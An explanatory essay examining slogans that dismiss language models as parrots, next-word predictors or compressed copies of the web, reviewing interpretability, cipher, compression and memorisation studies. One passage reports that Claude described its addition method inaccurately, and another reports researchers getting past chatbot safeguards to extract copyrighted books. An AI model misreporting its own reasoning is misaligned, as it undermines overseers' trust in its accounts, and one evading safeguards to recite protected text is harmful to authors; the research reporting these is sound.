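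Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker's implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things and share their structure, and that implicit intentions are connections from these units to behaviour. Researchers can look for such units in a language model, and some have found internal models of what a text describes. So although Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend their premise by appealing to the design of these systems, it is partly empirical, and experiments could overturn it. If they are right, though, giving the model a camera or improving its performance would not help.

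They accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. One of their examples is a question about how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. A traveller who follows a model's correct directions will arrive, whether or not the model meant anything by them.

### What the authors say now

In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, posted in May 2026, Bender called the phrase "stochastic parrots" a description or a metaphor, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She rejected the word "just", which others often put in front of it. She also granted that models trained on both images and text have a very thin form of understanding. Most leading chatbots now accept images, so this concession may cover many of the systems that people call parrots.

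In a March 2026 post, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", objected to people applying the phrase to AI as a whole. Bender made the same point in June in an IEEE Spectrum interview by Gwendolyn Rak, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*. According to a summary by the news site AInauten, she said that the phrase was only for language models and was not an insult. Bender (2026) has also complained that "artificial intelligence" covers unrelated technologies, from programs that choose chess moves to programs that calculate the shapes of proteins.

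*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) defined language models as systems trained to predict strings of text, but the phrase "stochastic parrот" has a different popular meaning. The heading of a January 2024 Wall Street Journal column, reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, presented it as a name for AI that suggests programs "are just mimicking whatever they see". Miller (2026), in *Daily Newsletter*, calls it a "dig" that people use to mean language models are unintelligent machines for filling in blanks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, evidently took it as one, since he posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" (quoted in Tyson, *LLM?*).

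Bender's interviews may have helped to spread the popular meaning. Her *Media* page lists a 2023 La Repubblica article whose headline quotes her, in Italian, as saying that ChatGPT is "only a parrot". The headline of a 2025 Swiss radio interview has her calling AI a stochastic parrot with no faculty of reasoning. Editors write headlines, so these are weak evidence of her exact words, but readers had seen the phrase used this way for years before she and Mitchell published their corrections. In 2024, WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* quoted her as saying that the phrase was a way "to make vivid" the idea that these systems do not understand. It also reported her view that they do not reason or create, which sounds much more like a claim about what the systems can do, whereas "do not understand" can be a claim about meaning.

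Altman's reply does not answer Bender's argument. The education researcher Stephen Downes made a more careful version of that reply in *You Are Not a Parrot*, on downes.ca, writing that if human thinking takes place in a neural network, it is essentially stochastic too. This would be a good answer to anyone who thinks that chance rules out understanding, but Bender and Koller's complaint was that a text-only model, unlike a person, never meets the things that words are about. Downes is right, however, that the octopus story assumes what it needs to prove, namely that statistical learning from form could never produce meaning.

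### What a metaphor can support

If "stochastic parrot" is a metaphor and not a hypothesis, then no new ability can refute it. Aaronson's joke that the parrots had proved the Riemann hypothesis works against people who thought that parrots could not prove theorems, but Bender can reply that the phrase never implied this. She must then also accept that the phrase gives no reason to expect that language models will fail at medicine, or that progress will stop. People who used it to make such forecasts needed another argument, and many of them had none.

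The popular version of the comparison predicts that a language model will do badly when nobody has written the answer down, because a parrot repeats phrases it has heard. This prediction has failed often enough, most clearly in mathematics, that the comparison now misleads people about what models can do.

Calling the phrase a description does not protect it in the same way, because a description can be inaccurate. The 2021 definition contains several claims that can be checked separately. Models do choose tokens according to probabilities, but "haphazardly" is a strange word for the result of training that penalises every poor prediction. Researchers can investigate whether models stitch together sequences from their training data by comparing that data with the outputs. The claim that the text is not grounded in "any model of the world" is about what happens inside the network. Salvaggio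 reads it more narrowly, as a claim about what the text is based on rather than about the network, but the text might well be based on such a model if the network contains one.

In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, Salvaggio said that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agents, and he prefers to call groups of them "stochastic flocks". He reads the original phrase to mean that these systems produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. The point about accountability is worth keeping. Bender and colleagues proposed asking whether a system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A company could accept that responsibility by changing its contracts, without changing the network.

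Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise writers to describe computer systems by what people build and use them to do, and to avoid "aggrandizing metaphors about cognition". This is good advice, but like Morgan's Canon, it guards only against crediting systems with too much. Belittling metaphors about cognition, such as "parrot", can mislead readers just as badly.

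## "It only predicts the next word"

"It only predicts the next word" looks like a statement of fact, unlike the metaphor "stochastic parrot", and it is largely accurate apart from the word "only", which is in dispute. Developers first train language models to predict text, and the finished models still produce it one token at a time.

### From "predicts" to "only predicts"

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic that AI is a con and that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". The journalist Kelsey Piper quoted him in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. It is technically true that the models predict words, but to reach Harper's conclusion a critic must also assume that a system which predicts words does nothing more. Critics seldom state or defend this assumption.

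Cappelen and Dever call the unsupported step the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but people don't conclude that it is just dyed linen and cotton, because they know it is also worth a hundred dollars. Cappelen and Dever think the same rhetoric is more persuasive when people are less sure what else is true of something, as they are with language models and even their own brains.

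A more careful critic could supply the missing premise by claiming that word prediction explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this. The critic would have to explain all of a model's relevant behaviour using text statistics alone, and nobody knows how to do that. They add that if "everything a model does" includes understanding and answering questions, the critic has granted the abilities in dispute, and if it excludes them, the critic has assumed without argument that the model lacks them.

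The dilemma proves too much, because it would also protect ELIZA. Weizenbaum fully explained ELIZA's replies without first assuming that it understood nothing. Critics of language models could do the same if they had an equally complete explanation, but they don't. "It predicts the next word" describes the network's output but not how the network produces it.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe a closely related mistake that they call the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they infer that a system lacks an ability because its workings can be described in lower-level terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because its activity is a collection of neural firings.

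Arguments from a system's low-level workings can be sound. Millière and Buckner accept them when they include evidence that this kind of system is inherently incapable of the task. For example, a piano cannot hold a note at constant loudness because each hammer strikes its string once and then leaves it. To make a sound argument of this kind about language models, someone would have to name something that no arrangement of next-token predictions could do and explain why.

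### What the training objective leaves open

In the first stage of training, developers adjust a network's parameters, written θ, to lower a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of a text, and the sum runs over all T positions. A position adds about 0.1 to the sum if the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01.

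The formula doesn't restrict how the network computes the probabilities. A table of stored sentences, a set of grammatical rules and a detailed simulation of the writer would all have the same loss if they gave the same probabilities.

Producing one token at a time does not limit what a system can write. Probability theory says that for any source of text, the probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A person typing an essay also produces it one character at a time, and an observer who knew that person well enough could assign a probability to each next character.

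Predicting some texts well requires working something out. After "4,817 + 2,956 =", the right continuation is 7,773. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a network might store all their sums. But there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, too many for any network to store. A model that reliably got those sums right would have to be calculating in some way.

The same is true of a syllogism with invented words: "Every blick is a dorn. No dorn is a fep. Rill is a blick. Is Rill a fep?" The next word should be "No". If the second sentence is changed to "Every dorn is a fep", the next word should be "Yes". The training data has no facts about blicks that could help, because the word is invented.

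However, a network could get both versions right by answering "No" whenever that word appears in the premises, a shortcut much like BERT's. The shortcut fails on the question "Is Rill a dorn?", but training penalises it only if the data contain enough such cases. The examples therefore show that predicting words can require calculation and inference, but not whether a particular model carries them out.

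Scott Alexander made the general point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He thinks people who use the slogan confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. He too uses the example of natural selection, which favoured brains that helped people reproduce, although someone solving a maths problem need not be thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds that, according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. Children may learn to add partly because it helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, people are predictors in much the same sense as language models, but his main point doesn't depend on the theory because the example of natural selection is enough to support it.

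Alexander's argument about levels removes a bad reason for assuming that a network does something trivial, but it cannot establish his further claim that the processes inside both people and AI systems "look like good, normal thinking". To find out what a network does, researchers have to examine its internal processes.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Game records are useful for this purpose because researchers know exactly what situation each record describes. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that one can treat a chess game as a sentence and each move as a token. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with Othello, a simpler game.

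Othello players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the player then turns the trapped discs over, which changes their colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game. The legal moves depend on the discs' current colours, but the record of a game lists only the squares on which the players moved, such as E3 or D3.

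Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost every time, either because it had picked up patterns in the lists of moves or because it was keeping track of the discs.

To find out, they trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out where the discs were from Othello-GPT's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a game. The probe succeeded, but this was not conclusive, because the probe might have reconstructed the board itself from traces of the moves. In that case, Othello-GPT might never use the information.

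The team therefore edited the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, on which different moves would be legal. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to match the altered board, although the list of moves in its input was the same. This is strong evidence that the network used an internal record of the board to make its predictions.

Neel Nanda and colleagues reported a simpler version of that record in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A linear probe can read this code, and because it only adds up weighted activations, it could hardly be computing the board state itself. Nanda and colleagues could change how the network represented a square simply by adding a vector at each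 layer.

If these results are right, training on next-token prediction can produce a model of what the text describes. But an Othello board is small and its rules are exact, so the results don't show that a language model has a comparable model of bears or contracts.

### Steps and plans inside Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because each seems to do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers built a substitute model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced each other and the final output. They then tested the tracing by suppressing or activating those features in the original model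 and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only been recalling a similar sentence from its training data, its answer would not have changed in this way. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin active in the same answer, so Claude was using both a shortcut and a two-step inference.

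In another test, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, whereas a system that improvised word by word would look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. These features also influenced the words in between, including "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

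The team then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases Claude ended the line with the chosen word, usually changing the rest of the line to suit it. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted the rhyme finding with the view that models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines". Claude still produced the line one token at a time, so "predicts the next word" correctly describes its output. But the experiment contradicts the assumption that a system with this kind of output cannot prepare for a later word.

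Some of Claude's internal features are shared across languages. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active each time. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found using an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym in the language of the question. Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

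The researchers also looked at how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. The second set used a memorised table of one-digit sums, like the one children learn. It was also active when Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. Predicting the volume's year, 1995, required adding 36 to 1959.

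When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do. Nothing in the tracing matched this, so Claude's account was wrong. Alexander's suggestion that the processes inside a model look like normal thinking is also wrong, at least for this sum, though the processes were not trivial.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published successful cases. In about half the poems they examined, they found no features for a planned rhyme, either because the method missed them or because Claude had not planned one. Their cases show that a language model can infer in steps and plan ahead, but not how often it does either.

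### Accurate predictions without a map

The training task doesn't determine how a model makes its predictions, so a model may also predict well with a poor mechanism. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues compared two Othello networks from Li's project, one trained on computer-generated games and the other on championship games. They sometimes replaced a network's chosen move with another legal move and let it continue. The network trained on computer-generated games still played legal games almost every time, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

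Both networks learned to predict the next move, so the difference came from their training games. A plausible explanation is that champions avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict their play fairly well from familiar patterns without tracking the board accurately, but this fails in positions that champions rarely reach.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on directions for taxi journeys through New York and tested whether the networks had learned a coherent street map. If two journeys to the same destination reach the same corner by different routes, the same onward routes should be possible for both. A network trained on random routes passed this test every time when the researchers considered only the next turn, but only half the time when they considered longer onward routes. Anyone who checked its predictions one turn at a time would have wrongly concluded that it had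 learned the map.

A later study by Vafa's group, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits had learned Kepler's account of them or Newton's. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go. Newton explained them by a gravitational force, which also accounts for tides and falling apples. The researchers gave the trained network a little information about a new task and observed how it extrapolated, because it should fall back on whatever it had already learned. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have extrapolated in line with the forces on the planets. It did not, although it predicted the orbits very accurately. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), this was true even after training on as many as 20 billion tokens.

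These results show that accurate predictions alone don't prove a model has learned the underlying laws. But they don't show that the network had learned nothing about orbits. Kepler also predicted orbits without Newton's force, and a network trained on a task that ellipses can solve has little need to learn anything deeper. The results also don't show that prediction can never lead to Newton's laws. The subtitle of *From Kepler to Newton* attributes what such networks learn to their "inductive biases", the tendencies that make a network favour some solutions over others. All these networks were also small and learned from a single kind of data.

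The criticism is useful because it helps us predict where a network will fail. For example, a network with a faulty map should do badly after a detour. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks which did better on their tests of underlying structure were better at learning new tasks that depended on that structure.

### What the training task does predict

The training task doesn't determine the mechanism, but it may still affect a model's behaviour. Thomas McCoy, who had helped to expose BERT's shortcut in 2019, looked for such effects with Yao and other colleagues in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the earlier ones. The team predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

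They derived this from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the second how probable the output is as text. When someone decodes a cipher, only one message fits, so the second factor should make no difference. But if a network has learned the cipher imperfectly, several messages may partly fit, and the second factor will favour the one most like ordinary text.

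They tested this with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences, but only 13% when they were improbable strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" As predicted, its mistakes also tended to replace improbable wording with more probable wording. For example, it decoded "of their owl" as "of their own".

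The team also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages when the cipher moved letters by one place and 76% when it moved them by three, but only 2% when it moved them by two. Shifts of one and three are common in texts about ciphers, partly because Julius Caesar used a shift of three. Someone who understood the general method from those two cases could also decode a shift of two. So GPT-4 was evidently not using the general method when it answered straight away.

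Other comparisons made alternative explanations of the results less likely. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time but into reverse order, which people mention far less often, only 32% of the time. With numbers, where both orders are common, it scored 82% for ascending and 80% for descending. Tokens did not explain the trouble with letters either, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a list of single-token words.

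McCoy and colleagues claimed that some tasks are harder for these models, not that the models cannot do them. They mostly asked for immediate answers and noted that asking a model to work step by step can greatly improve its accuracy. They compared the effects to human back pain, which results partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for life on four legs. Back pain is evidence about our ancestors, but it doesn't show that people cannot walk.

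A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model still decoded far more of the most probable messages (92%) than of the least probable (47%), though it did much better than GPT-4 on both.

Task rarity had a smaller effect on o1, and the effect was harder to see. GPT-4 had scored only 3% when asked to form a word from the second letter of each word in a list, whereas o1 scored 99.9%, almost the same as on the more common first-letter version. But o1 wrote far more hidden reasoning for the second-letter version, so the rare task still took more effort. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 again did better on alphabetical order than on reverse order.

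This is a much better use of facts about training than the slogan. McCoy and colleagues predicted which questions would cause trouble and which wrong answers the models would give. Users could act on these predictions by checking a model's work most carefully when the right answer is unusual. The team also suggested that letting a model run Python code might help, as agents now routinely do, because a short program decodes an improbable message as easily as a probable one.

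### Training by reward

In 2023 McCoy and colleagues concentrated on next-word prediction partly because that stage of training was much longer than the later one. This has changed. In *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, published in September 2025, Stephanie Chan pointed out that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, spent half of its training computation on reinforcement learning. This stage has a different objective, which in its simplest form is to raise the average reward:

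J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete answer from the model, and r is the reward, which might be 1 if a proof passes a checker and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers describe the same network differently at this stage. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), for example, the model is a "policy", or rule for choosing actions, and each token is an action.

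The formula contains no real next token for the model to predict, so the model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how a human text would continue. Chan notes that models can now discover sequences of actions that are not in their original training data. She still thinks Bender and Koller's argument has a lot of truth in it, and that language models lack grounding in fundamental ways compared with people.

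Piper had made a similar point about the later stages of training. According to Alexander, some of her readers answered that these were just extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a mathematical study of a simplified case, gives their answer some support. The model in this study first learns from a mixture of short answers and longer ones that include the working. It then generates its own answers and trains on those that earn a reward. The first round of this reward-based training is equivalent to next-token prediction on a mixture with a different share of long answers. But the model is learning from its own successful attempts, so it is no longer predicting only what people wrote.

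Another objection is that rewards teach a model little it could not already do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats a language model as a fixed set of skills and assumes that reinforcement learning only changes which skill the model selects at each step. This assumption is based on experiments suggesting that such training mainly selects and sharpens what the model learned in the first stage. If so, the individual skills come mostly from next-token prediction. But a model that has learned when to use each skill can combine them in ways nobody has written down. Ten skills in a sequence of fifty steps allow 10⁵⁰ combinations, and no collection of text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

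## "A blurry copy of the web": compression and memorisation

Critics can grant that a network trained to predict text may learn to calculate and infer, and still suspect that most of what it contains is the text itself in squashed form. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave this suspicion its best-known wording in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). (A JPEG is a digital photograph, compressed to save space.)

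### Chiang's photocopier

In 2013 workers at a German construction company photocopied a floor plan of three rooms, which measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. The copy labelled all three rooms 14.13. The photocopier saved space by storing a single image for regions that looked alike, and it had stored one image for all three labels. The error was easy to miss because the wrong numbers were sharp. The photocopier's compression is called lossy because it permanently discards information, whereas lossless compression restores the original exactly.

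Chiang then asked readers to imagine storing all the text on the web in one per cent of the space it needs. Such a program would keep statistical regularities instead of the words, and would answer questions with the gist of what it had stored. He thought ChatGPT was much like this, with false statements that are compression errors like the wrong floor areas. He said it fills gaps by interpolation, as an image program estimates a lost pixel from the pixels around it. He added that "you'll never get an exact match" for a passage. He argued that the model gives the illusion of understanding because it rephrases instead of quoting, which makes it resemble a pupil who puts ideas into her own words.

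The comparison was useful to users in 2023 because it implied that false statements would look as polished as true ones, and that people could find them only by checking another source. Its vaguest part is the idea of interpolation. For pixels, interpolation means taking an average, but Chiang's example for text is a description of losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. There is no agreed way to average that subject and that style, so "interpolation" describes the result without explaining how the model produced it.

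### Prediction as compression

Chiang had better grounds for linking language models with compression, because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent. If a model assigns probability p to a symbol, a program can encode that symbol in about log₂(1/p) bits.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short message the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A method called arithmetic coding starts with all the numbers between 0 and 1. It keeps the half that belongs to the first token, then a quarter of that half, then an eighth of what remains. The final stretch is 1/64 wide, and about six binary digits are enough to pick out a number inside it. This matches the formula's 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Anyone with the same model can retrace the steps from that number and recover the message exactly. With a worse model that gave each token a probability of 1/1,000, the message would take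 about 30 bits.

The loss that developers minimise in the first stage of training is therefore the average length of the compressed text, apart from the choice of units. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this equivalence to turn language models into lossless compressors. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. A blurry copy of web text would be little help with photographs, so Chinchilla must have picked up regularities in each patch while processing it. These figures exclude the size of the model. If it were included, the language model Llama 2 would turn a gigabyte of Wikipedia into about fourteen gigabytes.

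A table of sums shows why good compression need not mean copying. Take every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, a million in all, listed in a fixed order. Each answer is one of 1,999 numbers and takes about 11 bits, so storing all the answers takes about 11 million bits, or 1.4 megabytes. An addition program of a few hundred bytes can reproduce the whole table, and it also works for sums outside it. But if the answers were random numbers, no rule would generate them, and a compressor would have to keep all 11 million bits. Compression favours rules when the data has them and otherwise has to store copies, so calling a model a compressor does not tell us whether a given answer came from a rule or a copy.

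Chiang made much the same point with a calculator, but argued that GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had not learned the rule. It almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to 10% with five digits. He accepted that it was not simply repeating memorised sums, since most of them do not appear on the web. This was a fair robustness argument about GPT-3, and it shows that training does not always produce the shortest description. A model may also learn something between the school method and a list of answers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for addition.

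Chiang also said when his analogy would stop applying, which few deflationists do. He wrote that if models began to produce text good enough to train new models, people should have confidence in that text, though he suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. Developers now routinely train reasoning models on the models' own successful attempts at mathematics and programming. This largely meets his condition in those fields, but a checker has to pick out the successful attempts, so the unfiltered output may still be worse than the text a model learned from.

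### Copying word for word

Researchers usually test for copying by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with exactly the other 50. According to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that copying increases when the text occurs more often in the training data, the model is larger or the prompt is longer.

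In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books. They calculated the probability that a model would produce the exact next 50 tokens, and counted a passage as memorised if this was at least 0.1%. The threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87% to reach it.

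Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, the model from Meta that had memorised the most, could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection. But memorisation varied widely between books. With a stricter threshold of 1%, the passages Llama had memorised covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got Llama to write out almost the whole book. Pythia 12B, a smaller model trained on the same collection, had memorised 0.4% of the book.

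Cooper and colleagues also checked that their test detected memorised text rather than good guesses. They ran it on books published after Llama's training ended, and on a model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Almost all the passages that passed were copyright notices or famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which appear in many other places.

Commercial chatbots' safeguards against reciting books do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 76.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. After getting round the safeguards of two other models, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They tried eleven copyrighted books in all, and most attempts yielded 10% or less.

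So Chiang was wrong that users would never get an exact match. A model that can recite a novel is more like a photocopier than he supposed, so in one way his deflation did not go far enough. But language models also differ from a JPEG, which blurs the whole picture, because they store a few texts accurately and most hardly at all. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found this pattern in every model it examined, with memorisation scores clustered at the two extremes.

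### How much fits in the parameters

An exact match does not always prove memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that writes out the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰. It may have stored them, or it may have multiplied. They therefore compare the model with a reference model that has learned about such text in general. The number of bits that a model has memorised of a text x is roughly

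log₂(1/p_ref(x)) − log₂(1/p_max(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model gives the text, and p_max(x) is the higher of the two models' probabilities. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the model under test needs 50, the model has memorised 150 bits. If both need 50, it has memorised nothing specific to that passage.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences, which contain no rules to learn. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they used. They then trained models on real text. While the text fitted within a model's capacity, the model mostly memorised individual passages. Once the text exceeded that capacity, the model memorised less and began to predict unseen text better. A plausible explanation is that a network without room to store each passage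 separately has to store what the passages have in common. With enough data and no duplicates, the models completed unseen passages correctly about as often as training passages, so their remaining exact completions of training passages came from generalisation.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on another family of small models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge.

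For large models the exact figure hardly matters. One version of Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Even if the model could use all of them, it would have only one bit per 117 tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would have one bit per 520 tokens. English text takes about three bits per token even when a good language model compresses it. This model could therefore hold well under 1% of its training text word for word, so Chiang was right that most of the text must be lost.

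### Repetition

Repetition largely determines which texts a model memorises. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested this by training pairs of models on the same web text and adding book passages, biographies and test questions to the data for one model in each pair. They inserted some items once and others up to 256 times. The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation when the rest of the training data was five times larger. Memorisation of items that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. The larger models memorised items after fewer repetitions.

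The test questions show how memorisation differs from learning a skill. A single copy of a question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests. But the models did no better on other questions from the same tests, apart from a few small gains. On WinoGrande, which asks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, they did worse on memorised questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen.

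Developers remove duplicates from training data partly to prevent memorisation, but exact duplicates are not its only source. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence of "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a text from many partly overlapping passages. A search for an exact copy in the training data can therefore miss the source of a memorised answer.

### Facts, procedures and calculations

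Memorisation is not always a fault. Nobody can deduce the year a particular library opened, so a model must have stored it to answer reliably. The interesting cases are those where a model could either recall the answer or work it out.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to trace answers back to the documents that made them likely. The sure way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. They estimated it with a formula instead:

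influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L(z, θ) is the loss on document z. The matrix H describes how the total loss curves around the trained parameters. In effect, the formula gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters, and how much a small push in that direction changes the probability of the answer.

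They ranked 5 million training documents by influence for two models from the company Cohere, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones for each model. For the smaller model, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The researchers found steps of the answer in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the gap was not due to the mathematical answers being missing from the collection. The influential documents for mathematics tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line, for example, formulas or code for calculating slopes ranked high. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

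Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more. *Under the Influence* (2026) also notes earlier evidence that influence scores mostly follow the surface structure of a text and often fail to find facts. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simple word matching does better than influence methods on some tests and worse on others. Documents about slopes might therefore rank high partly because they look like the question. However, Ruis and colleagues mostly found no shared influence among control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning.

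In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) intervened inside a model instead. They split some of its weight matrices into components and removed the ones that matter little for most text, because recited passages rely on them unusually heavily. They then measured how much of its original score the model kept on different kinds of task.

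| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

If the model had done everything by recitation, its logical reasoning should have collapsed too. The mathematics results are harder to interpret. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised such sums or needed specialised parts of the network to calculate them. Either way, the example fits Ruis's finding that models learn general methods from documents, since a model can have a general method for a problem but a fragile way of doing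 the arithmetic in it.

### Checking a claim of memorisation

Models both memorise and generalise, and how much they do of each depends on the task and on how often a text appeared in the training data. "It memorised that" is therefore a claim about a particular answer. It is a good first guess when a model recites a famous novel, but not when it adds two twenty-digit numbers that somebody has just made up.

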